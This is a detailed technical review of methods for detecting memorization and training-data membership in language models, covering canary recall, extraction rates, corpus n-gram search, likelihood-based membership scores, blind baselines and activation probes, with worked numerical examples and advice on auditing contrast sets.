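Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, planted canaries, which are made-up strings that appear nowhere else, in the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each contained a random code of 16 characters between fixed words. They then fine-tuned the model on data without the canaries and measured the change in loss over the first 20 tokens and over the 13 tokens of the code. They also checked how many canaries greedy decoding still reproduced. Three of their cases were:

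| Canaries and later fine-tuning | Loss change, first 20 tokens | Loss change, code only | Greedy recall afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully learned, then locating items in screenshots | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 88% |
| Fully learned, then refusing harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% |
| Partly learned, then locating items in screenshots | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% |

In the first row, the 20-token loss barely changed, but recall fell from 100% to 88%. The errors were in the last token of the code, which lay outside the 20-token window. Allowing 16 outputs per canary instead of one recovered 58 of the 60 failures.

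In the second row, the loss rose although the model still recited every canary. About 99% of the increase came from the fixed words before the code. In the third row, the model could not recite any canary before or after, but the loss over the first 20 tokens fell, which could be mistaken for better recall.

The changes in loss are tiny, and Fan and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results. They used 20 canaries of each type, three random seeds and one main model. Two smaller models didn't show the same three patterns. The study therefore shows that the measures can disagree, but not how often. Anyone checking a contrast set should compute loss over the distinctive words of a text, not only its opening, which may be a standard header, and should also run a completion test.

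### What success and failure prove

Reciting a passage is strong evidence of memorization only when the passage is long and distinctive. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with passages from articles written after that data ended. Greedy decoding reproduced the 10-token suffixes of 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so predictable wording would account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to match text in the training data.

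Comparison passages also provide a principled threshold. Take $N$ new texts that the model can't have memorized, with the same source, format and length as the text in question, and compute $q$ for all of them. Then calculate

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of new texts with } q \text{ at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

With 99 new texts, none of which reaches the candidate's $q$, the result is 0.01. If the new texts are a fair match, an unmemorized text would produce a result this low at most 1% of the time. The calculation also accounts for prompts that contain the answer. If the prompt asks the model to repeat a passage it has just been shown, the new texts score as high as the old ones, and the test detects no memorization.

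Recitation doesn't prove that the training data contained an exact copy, since near-copies can be enough. In the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, removing near-copies as well as exact ones cut the share of sequences the model could still complete from about 40% to about 1%. Someone building a contrast set can ignore the distinction, because a model trained on near-copies of a passage can still have learned its wording.

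Failure to recite a text is much weaker evidence than success, since a model can fail on a familiar text for several reasons, such as a prompt that is too short. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

A chat model may also not continue a text it has memorized. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, tested three leading models by giving them the first 35% of each question. They mostly refused or wrote something only loosely similar. The paper reasonably concludes that there is no strong evidence of memorization, but a model that had memorized the questions and refused to complete them would give the same result.

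A model may have memorized a passage too weakly to recite it in practice. Cooper and colleagues used new books by the same authors to find how high $q$ can go without memorization in Llama 3.1 70B. The highest values were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, far below the 0.1% threshold in the 2025 book study. By this lower standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book was recoverable within 100,000 samples per passage, so an ordinary recitation test would have missed more than half of the book.

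A model can learn a text's content without memorizing its wording. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, they recovered no passage long enough to count as extracted, but the output followed the book's plot and used its characters' names. A direction could also reflect this familiarity, and detecting it requires other methods, such as membership inference.

### Recording recitation rates

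The rule is to run the same test on every text on both sides of the contrast set, in the model that will be probed, and to publish the two rates next to any direction fitted to the set. For each side, record:

- how many texts were long enough to test with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix;
- the share of those that greedy decoding completed exactly;
- the share with at least one window where $q$ was 0.1% or higher;
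- the prefix length, the sampling settings and the exact model version.

Texts that are too short for the test count as untested, not as texts the model failed to recite. Most sets of single sentences, such as "Shakespeare wrote Hamlet", are in this group, and the test gives almost no information about them.

Suppose the model recites 30 of 50 positive texts and none of the 50 negative ones. If memorization has the same effect as in the two-factor example, $\Delta f$ is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the cosine between the difference of means and the concept is 0.74. If the model recites none of the positive or negative texts, the result should be recorded as "no recitation found", because one set may still be much more familiar to the model than the other.

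## Checking whether the text was in the training data

When a recitation test finds nothing, a researcher can still check whether the model was trained on the text. The most direct way is to search the training data, if they are public. Otherwise, the main evidence is the probability the model assigns to the text. Researchers have developed several membership scores based on this probability.

### Searching the training data

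The usual method is to search the corpus for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *Infini-gram* (2024) made this fast for corpora of a trillion tokens. It sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other, so finding the first and last gives the count.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more compact index of 46 terabytes of text. It covers the Pile (Pythia's training set), a large filtered web corpus and three web crawls from early 2025. Anyone can query it through a web page, and most counts take a few seconds.

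To test a long text, Xu and colleagues start a 50-character window at each word and compute the share of windows that occur somewhere in the corpus:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of windows found at least once}}{\text{number of windows}}$$

If a passage has 40 windows and 10 of them occur in the corpus, $\eta$ is 25%. Xu and colleagues call a text clean if $\eta$ is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or above, and suspicious in between.

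Search also works for single sentences, where recitation tests give almost no information. "Shakespeare wrote Hamlet" has only 24 characters, too few for one window, but a researcher can count how often the whole sentence appears and compare that with the count for "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". For a contrast set of short statements, these counts are the most direct measure of how much more often one side appeared in the training data.

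A high overlap doesn't prove that the corpus contains the text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) points out that every n-gram of a new text can occur in the training data, because the pieces may come from different documents. A model can also learn to complete a text that has no overlap with its training data. Liu and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning models on datasets that shared no n-gram of the chosen length n with a target text. One of their methods trained the model on many fragments of the target, each shorter than n. They concluded that no single value of n gives a satisfactory definition of membership.

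Paraphrases are a more common problem. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of all the training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks and acknowledges that the search can't find paraphrased or translated items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, estimated how much such searches miss by looking through Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, items that pose or solve the same problem in different words. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one. A standard 13-gram filter caught 0.10% of the confirmed MBPP duplicates and 6.09% of those for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. Combined, all the filters they tried caught only 0.57% and 10.87%, respectively.

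Embedding search finds more paraphrases. It converts each text to a vector representing its meaning and looks for vectors that are close together. However, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which describes this method for cleaning training data, warns that similar style can bias it. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the closest matches. Even among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

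Training on duplicates of some texts can also change how a model handles other texts that have no duplicates in the training data. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. A search of the training data for a question from the other half would find nothing, even though training had changed how the model handled it, so membership is only a proxy for familiarity.

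The developers of many popular models, including Llama and Qwen, have not published the training data. Searching a web crawl is a partial substitute, since a text that was common online before the model's training ended was probably in the data. Failing to find the text in the crawl is much weaker evidence that it was absent from the data, because the developer may have used other crawls, books or private collections.

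### Scores from the model's probabilities

The simplest membership score is the loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Training on a text lowers its loss, so a low loss suggests membership. But simple or repetitive text has a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it.

The Zlib score corrects for this by dividing the loss by the text's size in bytes after compression with zlib, a common compression program. Repetitive text compresses to a small size, so the division offsets some of its low loss. If the loss is an average per token, a longer text gets a lower Zlib score just because its compressed size is larger. The score is therefore useful only for comparing texts of similar length.

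Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least likely k% of tokens in a text. An unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on the text raises those probabilities. A higher average therefore suggests that the text was in the training data.

Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to two invented texts of ten tokens each:

| | Text A | Text B |
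|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | ten of 0.25 | eight of 0.8, two of 0.01 |
| Loss | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| Min-K% with k = 20 | −1.39 | −4.61 |

Every token in text A has a log-probability of −1.39, so the loss is 1.39 and the two least likely tokens also average −1.39. Text B has a lower loss, (8 × 0.22 + 2 × 4.61)/10 = 1.10, but its two least likely tokens average −4.61. B therefore looks more like training data when judged by loss, and A does when judged by Min-K%. Text B might be a new document made mostly of stock phrases, with an unfamiliar name in the middle.

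A reference model can help to distinguish text that a model trained on from text that is easy to predict. Suppose a second model, which has trained on neither text, has a loss of 2.00 on A and 1.10 on B. The first model has a lower loss than the second only on A, which suggests that it trained on A and that B is simply easy to predict. This comparison requires a reference model that hasn't trained on the text. Almost any language model has trained on the MIT license, so two models would both have a low loss on it, and the difference between their losses wouldn't show whether the first had trained on it.

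Comparison with a suitable reference model can work well after fine-tuning. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports that, for a small Qwen model fine-tuned on clinical notes, the ratio to a reference model had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for loss and 0.78 for Zlib. Repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds lowered all three AUCs by 0.06 to 0.07 but left their order unchanged.

Text from pretraining is much harder to detect, because the model usually sees each document only once or a few times among billions. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested how well reference models can detect it. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web texts. They could then compare the loss on any text between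 models that had trained on it and models that had not. When models made one pass over a typical amount of data for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, even with 256 reference models. Ten passes raised it to about 0.80 for one model.

The scores of individual texts were unstable. For many training texts, the chance of correct identification was close to 50%, and the answer could change with the random order of the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the same method, recommending it for ranking examples but not for identifying individual members of the training set.

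The ranking contained information that a recitation test would have missed. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. The model could not recite any of them in practice, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Classifiers that never query the model

Before 2024, membership scores seemed to work much better than this, with papers reporting AUCs of around 0.8 on large language models. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found that those results were not evidence of what the models had learned from their training data. They tried to separate members from non-members in eight published test sets without access to a model. These blind baselines beat the best published score on all eight.

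One of the test sets, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after January 1, 2023 as non-members. Das and colleagues extracted the dates from each page and guessed "member" if none was from 2023 or later. This caught 52.3% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The best published method caught 43.2% at the same error rate. A bag-of-words classifier, based only on which words a text contains, caught 94.7%.

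In another test set, the members and non-members differed even though they were posted only a month apart. The members were scientific papers from February 2023, and the non-members were papers from March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a formatting term from a conference with a deadline that month. A blind baseline built on single words narrowly beat the best published score, although both identified fewer than 3% of members at a 1% error rate.

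Newer test sets have the same problem. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reports that a blind baseline, which doesn't use the target model, reached an AUC of 0.999 on WikiMIA-24, slightly above the best published score of 0.998. WikiMIA-hard is a fairer test, since the blind baseline reached only 0.58 on it.

In a badly matched membership test or contrast set, the property of interest varies together with another property, a problem called aliasing. In WikiMIA, membership varies with date, so a score that tracks date appears to detect membership. In the license pair, permission varies with membership, so a direction that tracks membership appears to detect permission. High accuracy on more data of the same kind doesn't rule out aliasing in either case.

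A successful blind baseline is a less serious problem for a contrast set than for a membership test, because membership should not be detectable from the text alone, whereas a concept usually is. The license pair is not flawed just because the words "granted" and "denied" are enough to separate it.

### Results on matched texts

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) is the most careful comparison so far. Its benchmark uses OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, so the researchers could verify which texts were in it. The benchmark covers nine kinds of data, including web pages, code, scientific papers, mathematics and chatbot conversations.

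They drew non-members from the same sources as the training data and discarded any candidate with 20% or more of its 13-grams in the full training corpus. The average overlap of the remaining texts was 5.3%. Then they matched members to them on three properties:

- **Quality.** OLMo's developers had kept only texts above a quality threshold for some sources. Shi and colleagues took members from just above the threshold and non-members from just below it.
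- **Date.** Where texts had dates, they matched the average and the spread.
- **Vocabulary.** They searched for a set of members whose word frequencies were as close as possible to those of the non-members, with the same number of texts and almost the same number of tokens.

A bag-of-words classifier, trained to check the match between members and non-members, had an average AUC of 0.50 at telling them apart. Its AUC was within 0.02 of that for every kind of data.

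On these texts, the 15 scores that need no labeled examples had an average AUC of 0.58. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, scored highest at 0.68. Min-K% reached 0.66 and plain loss 0.65. Shi and colleagues also tested three methods trained on known members and non-members, the best of which also reached 0.68. Its AUC fell to 0.61 when its training examples came from other kinds of data, so it had mostly learned patterns specific to each kind.

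Even an AUC of 0.68 may be too high an estimate for ordinary web text. The 13-gram filter removes the non-members that most resemble training text, and *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* reports that such filtering can itself raise the AUC. In one of its Wikipedia tests, removing non-members with high overlap raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.67. A bag-of-words check may miss this effect because it ignores word order.

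In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the filter by using the order of training. They took a version of Pythia saved partway through its first pass over the data and treated texts from before that point as members and later ones as non-members. Because the order was random, the texts in the two groups should not differ systematically, and four blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Loss, Zlib and Min-K% scored in the same range on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. None of the six membership scores tested was significantly better than chance.

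Membership was much easier to detect for curated math data, meaning problems and solutions from purpose-built collections. Shi and colleagues averaged the eight scores that worked best overall and found an AUC of 0.86 on this data, compared with 0.59 on everything else. For the largest model, Zlib reached 0.99 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Web pages about math scored only 0.57, so the effect was not due to mathematics in general. The benchmark's web texts appeared an average of nine times each in the training data, yet they were harder to detect than one of the math sets, whose items appeared only 1.5 times, so repetition doesn't explain the effect either.

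If a contrast set takes its positive examples from a benchmark, such as GSM8K's training problems, and its negative examples are newly written, the model's probabilities may separate the two almost perfectly, whatever concept the set is meant to test.

To measure the effect of matching, Shi and colleagues also replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones for seven kinds of data, leaving the non-members unchanged. The AUC of individual scores changed by up to 0.42, and it sometimes fell. On web pages about math, it rose by 0.29 for loss and fell by 0.31 for Zlib. Poor matching can therefore hide a real difference in membership as well as create a false one.

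### Why a score cannot prove training on a text

Even a well-tested score leaves a problem when the question is about one particular text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, treat the question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the text $x$. To reject it, a researcher needs the false positive rate, which is the chance that a model trained without $x$ would still produce such a suspicious score:

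$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f, x) \in S\right]$$

Here $D_0$ is the training data without $x$, $f$ is a model trained on $D_0$, $T$ is the score, and $S$ is the range of scores that counts as evidence of membership. Estimating this rate directly requires a sample of models trained without $x$. For a large commercial model, nobody outside the company knows $D_0$, and retraining would be too expensive even if they did.

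Researchers usually compare $x$ with texts the model can't have seen, instead of comparing the model with other models. If those texts are newer, they differ from $x$ in date and topic, the flaw that the blind baselines exposed. Choosing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces the difference, but the test then covers only a narrow range of dates. The developer may also have collected a source much earlier than the official cutoff, in which case neither group of texts was in the training data.

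Another proposed test compares the probability a model assigns to a published text with the probabilities it assigns to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so the book could equally well have been about "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia, but on none of the books, would assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the novel.

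That error matters less for a contrast set than in a copyright case, because familiarity with the name can affect a probe or steering direction whichever document the familiarity came from. The comparison still needs matched texts, because simpler wording can also cause a difference in loss.

It is possible to prove statistically that a text was in the training data if part of the text was chosen at random. Suppose a publisher picks one of 1,000 codes at random and hides it in an article. If the model never saw the code, the publisher's choice can't have affected the model, so the code has a 1% chance of being among the ten codes with the lowest loss. A model's ability to recite a long, distinctive passage is also strong evidence that it trained on the text. Neither method helps with an ordinary text that the model can't recite.

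Zhang and colleagues still accept scores as a filter for selecting texts for more demanding checks, where an occasional false alarm does little harm. Scores can also support conclusions about large groups of texts. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models only when applied to many documents together. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for contamination using probes on activations, likewise treats it as much easier to detect in a whole dataset than in a single item.

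If membership scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.55 means that the average member and the average non-member differ by 0.18 standard deviations. With 50 texts in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.20, so chance could easily hide the gap. With 1,000 texts in each group, the standard error falls to 0.045, and the gap is four times that size. But a larger sample also makes differences in date or style between the groups easier to detect, so the groups still need to be matched on both.

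### What to compute for both sides

Loss, Zlib and Min-K% are worth computing for every text in a contrast set, because they need only one run of the model per text and none of the more complicated scores in OLMo-Detect beat Zlib. If the training data are public, the overlap $\eta$ or the exact count should come first, since it is direct evidence. A reference model is worth adding only if its training data are known to exclude the texts, for example because its training ended before they were published.

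Researchers should report the AUC between the positive and negative sides for each score. An AUC far from 0.5 is a warning even if membership isn't the cause, because a direction may track how predictable the text is rather than the concept. An AUC near 0.5 shows that the sides match on that score, but not that they are equally familiar to the model.

Researchers can estimate how much of a gap in loss comes from training by collecting new texts of the same kind for each side. Suppose the average loss is 1.8 for the positive texts and 2.9 for the negative ones, a gap of 1.1. If new texts average 2.6 for the positive kind and 3.0 for the negative kind, wording accounts for about 0.4 of the gap. The other 0.7 may come from training, if the new texts match the old ones in style, difficulty and date.

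A score that shows no sign of membership is very weak evidence that a single text was not in the training data. Suppose half of all candidate texts were in the training data and the score has an AUC of 0.68, with bell curves as before. A text that scores exactly like the average non-member still has a 45% chance of being a member, down from 50% before scoring. Unless the text is newer than the model's training data, it should be recorded as "membership unknown", not "novel".

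## Whether hidden states carry a general signal of memorization

Membership scores use only the probabilities a model outputs. The model's hidden states (its activations) contain far more information, so a probe on them might detect memorization that the scores miss. The two-factor model assumed that memorization moves every text along the same direction $v$, whatever its subject. If no such direction exists, familiarity can still contaminate a contrast set, but differently for each kind of text.

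Two 2026 studies looked for a general memorization direction in hidden states and reached different conclusions. Rupa and Andy report a signal in three language models. Florian Braun's *Excess Separability* found no reliable sign of one, even in a model trained 50 times on the same benchmark questions.

### Testing a probe on a passage it has not seen

A linear probe can separate almost any two strings because hidden states have thousands of dimensions. Rupa and Andy point out that a probe fitted and tested on a single memorized text and its control reaches an accuracy of 1.000 whatever the model has memorized. They therefore looked for a pattern that several memorized texts share.

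They took passages that the model had memorized, mostly software licenses and other boilerplate, and paired each with a control, an unmemorized paraphrase in the same register. They put 24 neutral openings, such as "Here is a passage:", in front of each text and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They then fitted a logistic probe to all but one of the pairs and checked whether it classified the held-out passage as memorized. Repeating this for every passage and averaging the results gives the leave-one-out accuracy at one layer. If a probe fitted to the Apache license and other texts recognizes the MIT license, it must be using something the texts have in common.

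What they have in common could still be vocabulary or style, so the protocol includes two null baselines. For the first, Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels before fitting the probe. Accuracy should then be about 0.5, and a higher figure would reveal an error in the procedure. For the second, which they call pure distinguishability, they ran the same test on texts that the model had not memorized and their controls. This measures how well a probe can generalize from ordinary differences in wording. Subtracting it from the leave-one-out accuracy gives the memorization gap. On GPT-2 Medium the two accuracies averaged 0.749 and 0.558 across layers, for a gap of +0.191. The gaps for the three models were:

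| Model | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | +0.347 |
| GPT-2 Medium | +0.191 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.297 |

The size of the GPT-2 gap depends on which passages are included. Dropping one of the seven passages at a time gave gaps from +0.095 to +0.250, with the lowest when the BSD license was left out. Two other checks showed much less variation but are less informative. Refitting the probes with five random seeds changed almost nothing, but logistic regression has a single best solution, so the seed should hardly matter. Resampling the neutral openings gave a 95% confidence interval of +0.184 to +0.196, which only reflects variations on the same seven passages. The Mistral result depends on only five passages, one of which did not contribute to the gap.

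The signal also didn't cover every kind of memorized text. On GPT-2 Medium, leave-one-out accuracy was 0.98 for legal text and 1.00 for web boilerplate, but 0.50 for code and for pseudo-Latin filler text. Code may have a different signal, or the probe may have had too few examples, since there were so few passages of each kind.

To test more than a handful of licenses, Rupa and Andy also collected 30 passages for Pythia-70M and verified that they appear in its training data, the Pile. The controls for these passages are also Pile documents, so any separation between the two groups would reflect how strongly the model had memorized them, not whether it had trained on them.

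### What else could produce the gap

A network with random weights has memorized nothing, so its gap should be zero. Rupa and Andy built one with the same architecture as Pythia-70M and found an average gap of +0.188. The trained model's gap in the matching run was +0.323, so more than half of that gap could come from the texts themselves. The second null evidently doesn't remove all the differences in wording.

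They answer that the untrained model's gap is concentrated in the early layers, where information about individual tokens passes through almost unchanged. At layer 6, the last layer, that gap fell to −0.04, while the trained model's gap was at its highest. This is the best evidence that training produced part of the signal, though it is weakened by another run on the same model, in which the gap was highest at layer 4.

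The paraphrases are also less probable than the originals by design, because the screening on Pythia-70M kept only pairs with a wide gap in perplexity. A direction that tracks how predictable a text is would therefore pass the leave-one-out test, since every held-out license is predictable too. Subtracting the second null doesn't remove this effect, because its texts failed the screening for memorization and so were not highly predictable. Comparison with the untrained network doesn't reveal the effect either, because that network has never learned which words are probable.

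The licenses are predictable because the model has memorized them, so on licenses a probe for predictability also detects memorization. But a model can also find new text predictable, such as a list of numbers in order. A direction that responds to both kinds of text is not specific to memorization.

Rupa and Andy did rule out a simpler explanation, that the probe detects legal language. They tested the GPT-2 probes on 19 legal passages that the model had not memorized. At the embedding layer, which contains only the tokens, the probe classified 93.9% of them as memorized. At layer 21, where the gap was largest, it classified only 14.9% as memorized. But this test has the same limitation, because unmemorized legal prose is probably much less predictable than a license the model can recite. They did not test new text that the model can predict as easily as the licenses. If the probe classified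 that text as memorized, it would be tracking predictability.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a similar result with the same ambiguity. Its probes used four or eight directions and separated memorized from non-memorized sequences with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.81 on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.90 to 0.93 on Llama-3.2-1B. The probe direction was nearly identical when refitted to different subsets of the data, but the paper warns that this stability doesn't show that the directions transfer to other domains or cause memorization.

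Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it had learned the invented sentence "The launch code for Project Orion is 88492", then applied the probe they had fitted to naturally memorized passages. It classified the sentence at chance at every depth but one, where accuracy was 0.521. They conclude that text memorized in pretraining and text memorized in fine-tuning leave different traces. The sentence also differs from naturally memorized passages such as licenses in length, style and subject, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but it does show that the probe doesn't detect memorization in general.

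### Removing the direction while recitation continues

Even a direction that reliably identifies memorized text may play no part in reciting it. To test this on Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy fitted a probe to all seven memorized passages at layer 4 and removed its direction from the activations at every token:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. If $h$ is (3, 1) and $\hat{w}$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). They then repeated the whole leave-one-out test on the altered model:

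| Layer | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.369 | +0.369 |
| 4 | +0.443 | −0.193 |
| 5 | +0.432 | +0.101 |
| 6 | +0.372 | +0.417 |

The signal disappeared at layer 4, but the model's log-probability on the memorized passages fell by an average of only 0.105 per token, and by at most 0.19. Perplexity on those passages rose from about 2.1 to 2.3. In a related test, subtracting a small multiple of the probe's direction from the activations lowered the log-probability by 0.190, compared with 0.178 for a random direction. The probe's direction was therefore hardly more important to recitation than a random one.

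But small changes per token add up over a passage. A drop of 0.105 in log-probability per token makes an exact 50-token suffix about 190 times less likely when the model samples its output. Greedy decoding is unaffected as long as the correct token remains the most probable, but Rupa and Andy measured log-probabilities in this experiment, not generated text.

They describe the signal and recitation as separable, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the model can keep assigning high probability to memorized text without this one direction at this one layer. The signal had fully returned by layer 6, so the model may still have used it there. Someone testing a contrast set should therefore expect that a familiarity direction can be easy to read even if removing it barely affects recitation.

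### Probes that read backward

A gap of −0.193 means that the probe was less accurate on memorized passages than on the null texts. Null accuracy averaged about 0.45 in another run on this model. If it was similar here, accuracy on the memorized passages was about 0.26, and reversing the probe's answers would make it right about 74% of the time on those passages.

This matters most for the paper's main method, which fine-tunes a model so that memorized passages and their controls score the same on the probe. Its subtitle describes the result as erasing the signature "below chance". On Pythia-70M, probe accuracy after this training was 0.107, which looks like nearly complete erasure. An appendix instead reports sign-corrected accuracy, the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy:

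$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{corrected}} = \max(\mathrm{acc},\; 1-\mathrm{acc})$$

The corrected figure is 0.893. On GPT-2 Medium, the correction changes 0.061 to 0.939. The probe was close to guessing under both measures only on Mistral-7B, where the correction changes 0.417 to 0.583.

Correction also inflates chance results, because it turns below-chance accuracy into above-chance accuracy. If a probe guesses at random on seven passages and gets each one entirely right or entirely wrong, its corrected accuracy averages 0.66 and is at least 6/7 in one trial out of eight. Rupa and Andy put the 95th percentile of corrected accuracy under their null at 0.929, which is higher than the 0.893 for Pythia-70M.

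Leave-one-out testing can also produce reversed answers when there is no shared signal. Suppose three memorized passages differ from their paraphrases by +2, −1 and −1 along some direction, so the average difference is zero. Setting aside the first passage leaves an average of −1, so a probe fitted to the other two predicts a negative difference and gets the first passage wrong. Setting aside either of the others leaves an average of +0.5, and the probe is wrong again. Accuracy is 0 and corrected accuracy is 1.

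An intervention that removes the average difference between the two groups creates this situation. The reversed readings could therefore reflect a hidden signal, an artifact of the test, or both. Testing the probe on passages that were not used in the intervention would avoid the artifact.

### An earlier probe for training data

Braun instead asks whether activations reveal that a text was in the training data. The study responds to a method from *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024).

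Fitting a probe for membership requires texts known to be in the training data and comparable texts known not to be. To create both, Liu and colleagues gathered texts the model had not seen, either published after its release or written by ChatGPT, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on a random half. They fitted a probe to the copy's activations on the two halves, then applied it to the original model. This assumes that fine-tuning and pretraining leave the same kind of trace, which the Project Orion result gives some reason to doubt.

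On WikiMIA, the probe reached an AUC of 69.8% for Pythia-2.8B, compared with 65.5% for the best method based on probabilities. But WikiMIA is one of the test sets that blind baselines can separate.

A better test uses the language models introduced in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), which were trained on data with benchmark questions deliberately mixed in. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was 54.0% for PubMedQA, whose questions had appeared once in the training data, and 51.9% for CommonsenseQA, whose questions had appeared twice. Both are close to the 50% expected by chance, and Liu and colleagues call detection at such low repetition unsatisfactory.

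With about 800 test questions on each side, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The first AUC is 2.8 standard errors above chance, which is weak evidence of a signal, and the second is only 1.3 above. A signal this small would be useless for classifying a single text.

### Requiring a probe to beat the surface text

Braun compares a suspect set, which may have been in the training data, with a reference set, which was not. Without contamination, a reader should be unable to tell from the text alone which set it came from. A probe's result counts as evidence only if the wording of the texts can't fully explain it.

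The first rule is to record activations before the model sees the answer to a question. Training on a benchmark tends to improve a model's answers, and activations recorded after the correct answer may reflect how well the model knows it. A probe on those activations could pick up that one set of questions is easier, or just the improved score. Liu and colleagues recorded activations after the model had read the whole text and a question about whether it was correct.

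Next comes a classifier built from nuisance features, which are properties that can separate the texts without any memory of them:

- the average token embedding, before the model has done any further processing;
- the frequencies of sequences of three to five characters;
- length, punctuation, digits and similar counts;
- the probabilities assigned by another model that has not trained on the texts.

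Subtracting this classifier's accuracy from the probe's is unreliable. In Braun's simulations without any contamination, it gave false positives between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on the number of nuisance features. Extra features made the nuisance classifier harder to fit and lowered its accuracy, which made the probe look better by comparison.

The protocol avoids this by comparing layers with one another, using weights that sum to zero. Suppose a probe's accuracy is 0.60, 0.64 and 0.68 at three layers and the weights are −1, 0 and 1. The weighted sum is 0.08. Subtracting 0.57 or 0.65 from all three accuracies doesn't change it, so it doesn't depend on the nuisance classifier's accuracy. That accuracy is still used to check the texts. If it is far above 0.5, the two sets are too different and the test is inconclusive.

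Accuracy can also rise or fall with depth for reasons unrelated to memorization. To measure this, Braun splits part of the reference set by a surface feature, creating two groups that differ in wording although the model has trained on neither. The split is chosen so that the groups are about as easy to separate at the embedding layer as the suspect and reference sets are. A probe's accuracy on these groups at each layer is the placebo baseline. The test statistic is

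$$T = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \left(A_\ell - A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}\right), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0$$

where $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$. In one simulation without contamination, the test gave a false positive 72% of the time without the placebo and 5% with it. Accuracy also depends on sample size, so the reference set must be twice as large as the suspect set, with one half for the comparison and the other for the placebo.

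The last component is a permutation null. Braun shuffles the labels "suspect" and "reference" many times, refitting the probe and recalculating $T$ each time. The p-value is approximately the share of shuffled results at least as high as the real one. Refitting accounts for uncertainty in the fitted probe. Resampling the texts with a fixed probe ignores that uncertainty and produced more false positives in simulations.

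### Audits of real models

Braun first audited Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The suspect sets were Wikipedia pages and GitHub code from the Pile's training set, and the reference sets were held-out texts from the same sources. The nuisance classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.521, so the sets were well matched. All four audits were negative, with p-values of at least 0.94. This is unsurprising because the Pythia models saw most of the Pile about once. On WikiMIA, the nuisance classifier scored 0.86 and the protocol gave no verdict.

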